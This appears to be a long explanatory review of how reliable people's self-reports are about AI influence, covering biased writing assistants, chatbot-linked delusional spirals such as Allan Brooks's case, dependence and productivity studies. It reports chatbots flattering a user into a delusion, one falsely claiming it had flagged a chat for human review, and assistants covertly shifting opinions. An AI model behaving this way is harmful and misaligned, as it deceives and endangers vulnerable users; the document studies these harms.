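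The design made it unusually easy for participants to notice a change in their opinion. The slider still showed their earlier answers, so they could see how far they had moved without relying on memory. Ordinary users have no such record. The table also shows only averages, which could match even if many individuals misjudged how much the AI had influenced them.

Participants also misidentified the AI's side 9.8% of the time when asked, after each reply, whether it supported or opposed the statement. A few of these errors may have been misclicks, but many seem to have been real misunderstandings. When participants misread the AI, their belief moved away from its actual position in 75% of cases, compared with 13% when they understood it. Participants who were unsure at the start misread it more often.

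A person can notice that her belief has changed, correctly trace the change to an AI's reply, and still give a misleading account of what the AI argued. For example, she might tell a friend that the AI persuaded her a claim was false when it had argued that the claim was true. Finding the mistake would require reading the reply.

### When is a shift easier to miss?

The evidence only roughly supports the idea that people notice a shift when an AI argues with them openly and miss one when it helps them write. The students who read about spanking knew that the article opposed their view, but they still missed most of the change in their belief. The participants who could see their earlier answer on a slider did better. Seeing a record of their old opinion may therefore help people notice a shift more than knowing that someone is trying to change their mind.

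A shift in opinion is especially easy to miss when an AI system is helping someone write. A person gradually won over by an argument may be able to point to the moment when she gave way. Jakesch and his colleagues found no such progression in their participants' posts, which the assistant influenced about equally from the first sentence to the last.

Writers may also feel that the new opinion is their own. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to show why opinions shifted, but suggested some possible reasons. People may have worked out their opinion from what they had just written, as Daryl Bem thought his essay writers did. Or the assistant's arguments may have come to mind more easily after people had written about them. In either case, a person who examined her opinion would find reasons that seemed to be her own. A third possibility is that people consciously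 adjusted their survey answer to match their essay. They would then have noticed the change, but might have attributed it to the essay rather than the assistant.

People are also less likely to notice a slant they agree with. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people wrote film reviews with the help of a biased assistant, and only those whose opinion of the film differed from the assistant's noticed the bias. One writer realised only when the researchers mentioned it: "I notice there was nothing negative about the movie". In the 2023 experiment, people were likewise three times as likely to notice an imbalance when the slant went against their own view.

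When a chatbot's agreement sustains a belief that would otherwise have faded, even a person who remembers his old opinion perfectly has no change to notice. This seriously limits what users can report.

Omissions are probably the hardest kind of influence to detect. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, found that they accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. Suppose a woman with no firm view on standardized tests sees three suggestions in their favour, checks them and finds them all true. She writes an essay supporting the tests and comes to support them herself. If a researcher asks whether the assistant misled her, she will say no, and she can point out that every suggestion she accepted was true. She could discover the slant only by thinking of the arguments against testing that the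 assistant left out. The study was not designed to prove that omissions change opinions, so this explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment.

These comparisons also mix studies with different topics and questions. A fairer test would present the same arguments openly and as writing suggestions, then compare how much influence people reported with how much their opinions changed. The first experiment by Williams-Ceci and her colleagues comes close, because one group read the AI's arguments as a list while another received them as writing suggestions.

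### "It works on other people"

People may also deny being influenced because they expect a persuasive message to affect others more than it affects them, a tendency the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. These expectations cannot all be right, since the average person can't be harder to influence than average. People could be underestimating the effect on themselves, overestimating the effect on others, or both.

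In 2004, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton compared people's estimates of attitude change with the actual change. People were fairly accurate about how much others had changed, but they underestimated how much they had changed themselves. If the same is true of AI, researchers might learn more about a chatbot's influence by asking users how much it sways people like them than by asking how much it has swayed them personally.

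The third-person effect fits the denials in the writing experiments, but people do not always deny that an AI influenced them. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, average perceived influence was above the midpoint of the scale for both facts and opinions, and many of the Italian participants said their opinions had changed considerably. Whether people admit influence may depend on what the admission implies about them. Correcting a factual answer after reading a source is reasonable, so people have no reason to hide it, but someone whose view of the death penalty shifted because a program kept finishing his sentences may feel that admitting it would make him look gullible.

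The failed warnings offer a way to test whether people's reports describe what happened to them. People warned about the assistant's bias shifted as far as people who were not, so if the reports are accurate, both groups should report the same amount of influence. If the warned group reports less, its answers must depend partly on what its members think of the assistant.

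## What do accounts of AI-related delusions establish?

Most people who used slanted writing assistants denied that the AI had influenced them, but people who describe a delusional spiral report an influence so strong that it took over their lives for weeks. Researchers can't ethically cause such an episode, so they have to rely on what people say afterwards, on the chat logs, and on what doctors, journalists and lawyers have written about the cases. In 2026, two Stanford-led teams studied interviews and chat logs, partly from the same people.

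### Interviews and logs from the same people

*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Participants had often started using a chatbot for practical work, then moved on to emotional support, role-play or building a grand theory with it. Several came to believe it was sentient. Some lost sleep or money, and some contacted strangers about their discoveries or tried to patent them.

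The team's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, reports that the nine participants came from one online community for people with this experience, and that each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers wanted to know what had happened and how people made sense of it in retrospect. Interviews suit the second question better, because people can report their present interpretation directly. But the chatbot may have helped shape that interpretation. One participant said of the chatbot, "I tried to get it to help me analyze the spiral."

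Jared Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 people for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Some participants had answered a survey about harm from chatbots, and others came through the Human Line Project, a Canadian non-profit that runs a support group. One person supplied 121,415 messages, nearly a third of the total, while five submitted a single conversation each.

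The researchers wrote 28 codes, such as "the chatbot implies that it is sentient", and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check each message against them. Gemini labeled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, meaning they flattered the user or agreed too readily. It labeled 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient, and 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking.

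To check these judgements, seven of the researchers coded 560 messages, half of them already flagged by the model and half chosen at random, with three people rating each message. All three raters agreed on 74% of the messages, which gives a kappa of 0.61 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The kappa between the model and the human majority was 0.57. The model flagged 49 of the 280 random messages, but the human majority accepted only 19 of those and found 6 that the model had missed. The model therefore counted about twice as many matches as the people did, so the published percentages may be too high. The counts of suicidal messages (69) and violent ones (82) are more reliable, because two researchers read every message the model had flagged in either category.

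Moore and co-authors mention that their colleagues interviewed many of the same participants, and that "their accounts corroborate their chat logs". This would be valuable evidence about how far to trust such accounts, but the paper gives no figures to support it. It also doesn't explain how many people's accounts the researchers compared with the logs, which statements they checked or what would have counted as a contradiction. The summary and poster by Yang and co-authors don't describe a comparison either.

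"Corroborate" could mean very little here. A man who spent months discussing faster-than-light travel with a chatbot is very unlikely to misremember the topic. It would be stronger evidence of reliability if he correctly remembered when he first had doubts, or whether he or the chatbot proposed the idea, without rereading the log before his interview. Moore and Desmond Ong also worked on both studies, so whoever judged the agreement may already have known the logs. In a stricter check, researchers would first list the claims in each interview, then have someone who had not heard it look for each claim in the log.

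Moore and his colleagues excluded logs that did not appear to show a delusion, so the remaining logs were bound to match their owners' accounts on whether one occurred. They don't report how many logs they excluded for this reason. If 25 people reported a spiral and six of their logs contained no sign of it, removing those six would leave 19 accounts that all matched their logs. The exclusion makes sense in a study of what happens during spirals, but it means the sample can't be used to estimate how often a reported spiral appears in the log. An excluded log also doesn't prove that its owner was mistaken, since people don't type everything they believe.

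Some of the 19 accounts have better support, because the journalists who referred those participants had confirmed the real-life events described in their logs.

### What Allan Brooks's transcript confirms

The best-documented case is Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto. The New York Times reported it in August 2025, and DT Next reprinted the article as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks gave the reporters his whole ChatGPT history. He had written 90,000 words in the conversation, and ChatGPT had written more than a million.

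The conversation began on 6 May 2025, when his son showed him a video about pi and he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He went on to discuss his own ideas about numbers and time, which ChatGPT called "revolutionary". He came to believe that he had found a formula that could break the encryption protecting global payments, and he wrote to warn the US National Security Agency and others. According to the reporters, he spent 300 hours with ChatGPT over 21 days. At the end of May he described the discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which said the chance that it was true was close to zero.

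A transcript is excellent evidence of who wrote what and when. Brooks's transcript supports his claim that he had doubts all along, a memory that an embarrassed person might invent. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, first at midnight on the first day, eight hours after the question about pi. The transcript also contradicts what he told ChatGPT at one point during the episode, that he had never doubted it.

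Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, and his lawyers reproduce several dated messages in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025). At 2:56 a.m. on 13 May, ChatGPT assured him he was not hallucinating. On 19 May he wrote that his brother thought he was "experiencing some sort of mania", and ChatGPT replied, "This isn't delusion. This is discovery".

| Claim | What the transcript shows | What it leaves open |
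|---|---|---|
| He kept checking whether it was real | More than 50 requests, each answered with reassurance | How far he believed the answers |
| ChatGPT shaped the belief | ChatGPT named the theory and reported tests that seemed to confirm it | Whether he would have formed some other false belief without it |
| He neglected sleep and food | Exchanges in the middle of the night, and a remark that he had not eaten that day | Whether the conversation kept him awake, or he was already sleeping badly |
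| He was well beforehand | Everyday questions about recipes and his dog | His state of mind when he wasn't typing |

His earlier state of mind is the hardest of these to recover, and published descriptions of it differ. His lawyers write that he had a "normal and self-sufficient life" in which he enjoyed cooking, films and time with his sons. The Times reporters learned that he had also been through a contentious divorce, during which he dissolved his business and turned to ChatGPT for advice. He used cannabis regularly, and used more as the conversation became stressful. His lawyers mention neither the divorce nor the cannabis in their account of his crisis. In both versions he had no history of mental illness, and every detail in both may be true, but they suggest different reasons why he was vulnerable.

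Two professionals also disagreed about him. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought the cannabis was significant. A therapist Brooks began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan was judging what he typed in May, and the therapist met him about two months later, so each may have accurately described what they saw. Brooks rejects the point about cannabis because he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. That history is relevant, but it doesn't show how a larger amount would affect him when he was hardly sleeping.

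No transcript can show what Brooks would have believed that May without ChatGPT. The reporters gave excerpts of the conversation to Gemini and to Anthropic's Claude, and both continued it much as ChatGPT had. ChatGPT was therefore not unusual among the chatbots of the time, but the test can't show what Brooks would have done if a chatbot had disagreed with him in the first week.

The way the episode ended is better evidence. Brooks gave up the theory soon after he described it from scratch to Gemini, which dismissed it. This suggests that he could still be persuaded by contradiction, and that ChatGPT's constant reassurance had helped to sustain his belief. However, his brother's doubts on 19 May had not persuaded him, and by the time he asked Gemini, he was already troubled that the experts he had written to had not replied. Gemini's answer may have persuaded him only because he was ready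 to accept that the theory was wrong.

### Later analyses of the same transcript

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the Brooks chats in full. He ran OpenAI's tools for detecting unhealthy flattery on one conversation with more than 200 ChatGPT messages. According to the complaint, which reproduces his results, the tools flagged 83% of ChatGPT's messages for "over-validation" and 86% for "unwavering agreement". The rates varied between conversations, so these figures may not describe the whole three weeks. But they support Brooks's claim that ChatGPT flattered him, and they don't depend on his memory.

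Adler also found a limit to what a log can prove, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). After the illusion broke, ChatGPT repeatedly told Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had no way of doing. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, yet he found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. He could confirm from the log that ChatGPT wrote the messages, but he had to ask OpenAI to learn that they were false.

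ChatGPT's apology to Brooks needs the same caution. ChatGPT wrote, "I reinforced a narrative that felt airtight," and Brooks's lawyers quote the apology under a heading which states that ChatGPT and OpenAI "acknowledge the manipulation". A Wall Street Journal headline, listed on a Tech Justice Law page, similarly reports that ChatGPT "admitted" making another plaintiff's delusions worse. But ChatGPT apologised to Brooks only after a long exchange in which he confronted it. A chatbot that agrees too readily with a user's theories will probably also agree too readily when the user accuses it of something. The messages from before Brooks confronted ChatGPT are much better evidence of what it did.

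The apology may still have affected how Brooks tells his story. On 24 May ChatGPT wrote him a complete account of the past three weeks, in which he had carried a "constructed destiny" alone and come through a "trial by fire". The chatbot that had misled Brooks gave him a first draft of his story, much as other members taught converts to Nichiren Shoshu how to describe their former lives.

### Did the user or the chatbot start the belief?

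Early in the conversation, Brooks remarked that current mathematics "seems like a 2D approach to a 4D world". ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, regards that reply as a turning point. Both Brooks and ChatGPT contributed to the delusion, since he had the idea and ChatGPT told him it was important. Brooks himself spoke of "our own mathematical framework based on my ideas". The delusion was his belief that he had filled a gap in mathematics in a few days and endangered the world's banks, not his initial suspicion that mathematics was missing something.

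Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for a general pattern in 19 logs from the same Stanford project. Their model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. For a user's message, it works roughly like this:

**log-odds of a delusional message = the user's usual level + influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages + influence of the user's own earlier delusional messages**

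Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets separate influences be added together. Each delusional message adds to an influence, which then fades at a steady rate. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages. When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the logs much worse. The table gives their estimates for each influence. A turn is one message from the person or chatbot being influenced.

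| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until half has faded | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

When a user wrote something delusional, the chatbot was very likely to match it immediately, but this effect soon faded. The chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier messages was the biggest factor in keeping the delusion in the conversation. This fits the Brooks case, in which ChatGPT kept defending the theory while he asked for reassurance.

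The results show what helps predict the next message, which is weaker than showing what caused it. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could be influencing both the person's messages and the chatbot's. For example, if a man becomes more manic over a sleepless night, his messages might grow wilder and the chatbot might match them. The chatbot's messages would then predict his next ones even if they had no effect on him.

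Errors in the coding could produce a similar pattern. Each message was coded only yes or no for delusion, and human raters disagreed with about a third of the yes codes on users' messages. If the coding misses a user's delusional hint but the chatbot elaborates on it, the chatbot's reply contains information about the user that the code for his own message lacks. The reply would then help predict his next message, and this would count in the model as the chatbot's influence. The improvement in fit was so large that neither problem necessarily explains all of it, but the model wasn't designed to rule them out.

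The labels also describe what people wrote, which they may not have believed. Some conversations seem to have begun as role-play or fiction and gradually become serious. Researchers would most want to find that change, but a log may look much the same before and after it.

In 1919 a psychoanalytic paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. These technologies shaped the content of the delusions without necessarily causing them. Chatbots differ because they answer, and can supply new material every few seconds, but the distinction between shaping a delusion and causing it is still useful in the Brooks case. He could hardly have believed that his formula had broken an encryption test if ChatGPT hadn't reported that it had, so the transcript is strong evidence about where that part of his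 belief came from. It is much weaker evidence that he would have stayed free of delusions if he hadn't spent May talking to ChatGPT.

### What doctors and press reviews add

Psychiatric records avoid some of these problems, because clinicians write them during treatment and may have known the patient before. Olsen and colleagues searched a large set of psychiatric case notes and, according to Moore and colleagues' summary, found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. These patients had mental illnesses and were already in contact with psychiatric services, so the notes are more likely to show an illness getting worse than a healthy person becoming ill. Chatbot use appears in the notes only if somebody brought it up, and the description of it may also come from the patient, in which case the clinician is recording a self-report.

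Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe one case, which they classify as new-onset psychosis associated with AI. They point out that press reports leave it unclear how often chatbots trigger a new psychosis and how often they worsen an existing one. Doctors can make that distinction better than reporters because they can examine the patient and ask about earlier symptoms. But one case can't establish that the chatbot caused the psychosis. Suppose one adult in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among 800 million ChatGPT users, that would be 80,000 people a year, and some would be using it heavily when they fell ill.

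Morrin's review in The Lancet Psychiatry relied on media reports, although Morrin and a colleague had already noticed patients whose chatbots validated their delusional beliefs, according to a Guardian article quoted by Slashdot. The review concludes that chatbots may encourage delusional thinking, especially in vulnerable people, and notes that in many cases the chatbot used mystical language to suggest that the user had special spiritual importance. Press reports were a quick way to find patterns in a new problem, but if reporters favor stories with mystical content, such language will seem more typical than it is.

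Retelling can also make one case look like several. Brooks, for example, appears in a newspaper, a lawsuit and a clinical discussion. The clinical discussion is by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, a group that includes several psychiatrists, and it relies on press reports for his case. Its details differ slightly from the Times account. It says he first used ChatGPT to discuss thought experiments, whereas the Times reporters describe him asking about recipes and a dog that had eaten shepherd's pie.

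### Support groups and a shared vocabulary

Much of this evidence is linked to the Human Line Project. Patriquin reports in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* that Etienne Brisson founded it in 2025 while a family member was in hospital after a breakdown. By January 2026 its support group had about 200 members, some of them friends or relatives of the person affected, according to Michigan Public (2026). Brooks, one of the first members, told Futurism's *Reality Check* that the group supports people after an episode and also tries to "break people out" of current ones.

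Brooks later became the project's first employee. In The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, he sorts members' delusions into three kinds: scientific, spiritual and persecutory. He is also a plaintiff and a frequent press source, and Moore's team thanks him and Brisson for connecting them with participants. These roles are no reason to doubt his honesty, but they do mean that the research, news coverage and lawsuits draw on overlapping groups of people. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their cases had been found separately.

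A group like this gives its members words for what happened. "Spiral" suggests that something gradually drew the person in, and "AI psychosis" names both an illness and its cause. Someone who joins while confused may soon describe her experience in these terms, as some former members of religious groups came to speak of brainwashing after meeting the groups' critics. In their poster, Yang and colleagues call for clearer names for these varied experiences than a single colloquial label.

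No one has measured how much the support group changes its members' accounts, but accounts from before they joined can help show what didn't come from the group. At the end of May, Brooks wrote to ChatGPT, "You literally convinced me I was some sort of genius." He then sent OpenAI's support team a report of what had happened. He blamed ChatGPT before he had a support group, a reporter or a lawyer, so none of them can have given him the central claim. They may have influenced which details he now emphasises.

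### Journalists and lawyers

The Times reporters found Brooks through a comment he had posted on Reddit. He was willing to be named and had kept all his chats, which made him well suited to a story that readers could trust. People who deleted their chats, or whose delusion faded after two uneventful weeks, are much less likely to appear in a newspaper. The Times also disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives readers a reason to check its interpretation but doesn't change the messages it quotes.

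News stories also help to create later accounts. McGill University notes that reports of "AI psychosis" seem to have appeared first on social media, then in the press and finally in academic papers. Moore's team announced its survey in places such as a Bloomberg feature on chatbot delusions, where readers had just learned what a delusional spiral looks like. The project's website, Stanford SPIRALS, asks visitors, "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" This is a sensible way to find people who were harmed, but heavy users who came to no harm have no reason to answer.

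Lawsuits shape accounts more directly, because a claim succeeds only if the story contains certain elements. Brooks, who is seeking damages, brought one of seven cases that two legal organisations filed on the same day (Tech Justice Law Project, *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases*, 2025). *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* (Tech Justice Law) alleges defective design and failure to warn, among other claims. It therefore helps his case if he was well beforehand, if a change to the product made him ill and if OpenAI had not warned him. His lawyers write that there were no warnings, but the Times reporters note that a line under every conversation read "ChatGPT can make mistakes". A court may or may not regard that line as a warning about delusions.

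Lawyers wrote some of the language in these accounts. The complaint describes Brooks's ordeal as "neither an accident nor a coincidence but rather the foreseeable consequence" of OpenAI's decisions. Fortune (2025) quotes the same words from another of the seven suits, about the death of a young man named Amaurie. The repeated phrase is not evidence that two witnesses independently described the same thing.

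OpenAI would benefit if the cause turned out to be illness or cannabis, so it has an interest in how these stories are told. But this conflict of interest is also useful because it gives the company's lawyers a strong reason to look for earlier symptoms, while the plaintiff's lawyers have good reason to demand the company's internal records. In an interview study, nobody has a strong motive to look for weak points in a participant's story. If the cases reach trial, they may produce better evidence about users' earlier lives than any of the research so far.

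### Why these cases can't show how common the problem is

Many people who have AI-related delusions will never report them. Some are ashamed. "I'm just a fool with dreams and a phone," Brooks wrote when he realized he had been deluded, and one person Yang and colleagues interviewed used the word "stupid". Others are still deluded and believe the chatbot told them the truth, so they would not say they were harmed. Some have died. One of the 19 people whose logs Moore's team studied died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

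Support groups reach people who would not appear in any official record. A search of psychiatric notes would probably miss a man like Brooks, whose therapist did not think he was ill. Groups also hear from relatives, who may notice a delusion while the user still believes in it. Without the Human Line Project, researchers would have far fewer logs and might have dismissed the early reports as a few odd stories.

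The Brooks transcript alone proves that in May 2025 ChatGPT could reassure a man more than 50 times that an imaginary discovery was real. An engineer can try to fix that without knowing how many other people it happened to. Most of the chats in Moore's study were with GPT-4o, an older model, so newer chatbots need to be tested separately.

Prevalence is the number of people affected divided by the number who could have been, and volunteers from a support group provide neither number. The percentages in the log studies don't measure prevalence either. The 15.5% in Moore's study is a share of the messages sent by users who had already reported harm, not a share of ChatGPT's users. Reports can also rise without a rise in cases, because more people come forward after each news story.

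OpenAI is one of the few organisations that can count apparent mental health crises across all its users. Brooks's lawyers cite its estimate that about 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, show signs consistent with mania, psychosis or acute suicidal thoughts. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. The estimate covers people who seem unwell while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. To find out how many of them the chatbot had harmed, researchers would need to know how many would have been just as ill without it.

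## Can people judge their own dependence on an AI system?

Someone can come to depend on a chatbot without believing anything false. A person who says "I'm addicted to ChatGPT" could mean that she uses it for hours, that she has tried to stop and failed, that she is attached to it, or that she can no longer write a letter without it. Questionnaires often combine these meanings into one score, although each needs different evidence.

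| Meaning | What others can check | What only she can report |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Minutes and messages in a log | Very little |
| Difficulty stopping | Whether she came back after trying to quit | Whether she wanted to stop, and how hard it was |
| Emotional attachment | Affectionate messages, which are an indirect sign | The attachment itself |
| Loss of skill or independent judgement | Her work without AI, compared with her earlier work | Loss of confidence |

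Dependence can mean heavy use or emotional attachment, and a person can have one without the other. A programmer may use AI for eight hours a day and forget about it on holiday, while a widower who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes before bed may dread losing it.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used two standard scales that overlap with several rows of the table. One measures "emotional dependence", which covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. The other measures "problematic use", which covers excessive and compulsive use that harms a person's health or social life. A high score on the second scale could therefore reflect long hours, failed attempts to stop, or the resulting harm.

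### How well do people estimate their own use?

People are poor judges even of how much they use a device. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined 106 results from studies comparing people's estimates of their digital media use with logs. The estimates correlated only moderately with the logs and were rarely accurate. Even perfectly correlated estimates can be inaccurate. If three people use an app for 10, 20 and 30 minutes a day and report 30, 60 and 90, their answers correlate perfectly with the log, but each is three times too high.

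Scores on questionnaires about problematic use matched the logs even less closely than people's estimates of their time did. One of Parry's co-authors explains in Flux that people find it hard to notice and remember what they do often and out of habit. Many people now use chatbots habitually, so their estimates of that use are probably no better.

### Questionnaires and logs from ChatGPT users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab avoided this problem in two linked studies by taking the amount of use from ChatGPT's records.

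*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. In November 2024, 4,076 people from the two groups answered a short pop-up survey. An AI model searched transcripts of voice conversations for emotional cues, such as a user asking for support or ChatGPT using a pet name. The researchers could compare survey answers with these cues for about 400 people.

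The other study was a trial, which Fang and colleagues report in detail. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person a version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or free choice).

The table shows how the questionnaires compared with the logs.

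| Group | Questionnaires | Emotional cues in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| People who called ChatGPT a friend | Agreed or strongly agreed that it was one | More than among other users |
| Power users, compared with ordinary voice users | Broadly similar answers | More on every measure, and over twice as many on some |
| Trial participants who began lonelier | Higher loneliness scores | More than among other participants |
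| Trial participants who reported more dependence early on | Higher dependence scores | No similar pattern |
| Trial participants with personal topics, compared with free choice | Less dependence, allowing for time spent | More |

People who call ChatGPT a friend seem to talk to it differently, so a researcher can learn something about their behaviour from that answer. The power users' answers are harder to interpret. They may not have realised how emotional their conversations were, or those who chose to answer the survey may have been less emotionally involved than other power users. Some of the cues also come from ChatGPT, and a user may not care that it calls her "honey".

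The dependence scores are the most puzzling, because people who said they needed the chatbot might be expected to write to it more emotionally. Few participants were very dependent (the average score after a week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5), which made a pattern hard to find. Writing emotional messages also doesn't necessarily mean someone is dependent. In the personal conversations, participants discussed treasured memories because the researchers told them to, and they could do so without feeling that they needed ChatGPT.

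### Did heavier use make people dependent?

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were more emotionally dependent on it and showed more problematic use at the end of the trial. They were also lonelier and socialised less, even after Fang and colleagues allowed for their earlier scores. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user for almost 28.

Participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so the extra minutes may not have caused the dependence. Someone whose relationship ended during the trial might have seen fewer people, felt worse and talked to ChatGPT more. The links were also modest. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and change in socialising, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

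On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT, the holidays or the time of year caused these changes.

The researchers did randomise the choice between text and voice, which should give stronger evidence. After they adjusted for time spent, participants who used either voice reported less dependence than those who typed. But the version people received affected how long they talked, which ranged from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Comparing people who talked for the same amount of time can therefore undo some of the balance that random assignment created. For example, people who talk for ten minutes a day by text may be keener users than those who do so by voice.

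The researchers also didn't measure dependence until the end of the first week, so the trial has no true baseline for it. Anyone who became attached to ChatGPT in the first few days would appear to have started that way.

### Approval in the moment and later regret

People's ratings of a conversation are another kind of self-report, and companies collect them in large numbers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what such ratings can miss. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by leading them to false beliefs, replacing their moral judgement or taking over decisions that should reflect their own values.

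Their classification separates two kinds of dependence that questionnaires often combine. Attachment is a strong emotional bond, as when a user treats Claude as a romantic partner. Reliance is needing Claude to get through ordinary life, as when a user asks whether to shower or eat first. Neither counts as disempowerment by itself. The researchers also note that losing a skill isn't always harmful, since people with GPS don't need to navigate by the stars.

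A log in which a user writes "I can't think for myself" still has some of the problems of self-report. She may have been exaggerating, and nobody tested whether she could make the decision alone.

Severe cases were rare. For example, about 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. To learn how users felt about such exchanges, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

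| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs up, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Could distort beliefs, moral judgements or actions | Higher |
| User seemed to have adopted a false belief | Higher |
| User seemed to have acted against their own values | Much lower |

Users who had adopted a false belief mostly went on believing it, so they had no reason to complain. Those who acted on Claude's advice, though, sometimes quickly realized that doing so had been a mistake. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I regretted it instantly".

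These results show that approval is poor evidence that a conversation did no harm. They don't show how often approval turns into regret, because the researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next. The low ratings in the bottom row are also partly a result of the method. The researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify those conversations, and people who regret a conversation seldom rate it highly. Someone who regretted the advice a month later and never told Claude would not appear in that row.

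A high rating can also be correct. A shy man who asks Claude to write every message to a woman he likes may be handing over a decision he should make himself, or he may be getting help he will still be glad of in a year. A researcher would have to ask him again later to find out.

### Misjudging what AI does for one's work

People who say they can't work without AI are partly predicting how much worse they would do. A 2025 trial shows how wrong such judgements can be. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced software developers list 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

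The 19% figure applies to the AI tools of early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. METR (2026) reported on a newer experiment with 57 developers. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the original trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect, but METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the developers who expected the most from AI often refused to take part.

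METR paid $50 an hour and let developers choose their own tasks, but a growing number refused to do half of them without AI, which is evidence that they found it hard to stop using it. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

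A refusal to take part is an action, so it doesn't depend on how well a developer describes herself, but it doesn't show why she refused. She may feel unable to work without AI, or she may reasonably prefer a tool that saves her time. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour, which made taking part less attractive for everyone.

In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Seven people gave at least two estimates of ten times or more. METR could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, learning how often people misjudge AI's effect may make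 their answers more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate.

None of this measures lost skill. A developer who works slowly without AI today may always have worked slowly, or may be out of practice. To tell whether she has lost skill, a researcher would need to compare the developer's unaided work with what she could do before she used AI, and with the work of similar people who hadn't used it.

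### Are people with AI friends lonelier?

In a November 2026 survey, Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab asked roughly 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries about their friendships. According to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), 33% had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell from the findings whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link.

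Adults report similar habits. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet use AI companions for emotional or social purposes. These figures seem much higher than the logs would suggest, since Phang and colleagues found that most power users rarely or never triggered most of the emotional cues. But surveys count people, while logs usually count conversations. A woman who asks ChatGPT for recipes 99 times and for comfort once can truthfully say she has used it for emotional support, though only 1% of her conversations would show it.

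The link between AI friendship and loneliness could also come partly from how people answer questions. Someone who readily admits to being lonely may also readily admit to having an AI friend, while a more guarded person denies both. A simple model shows how this works:

**reported AI friendship = actual AI friendship + openness**

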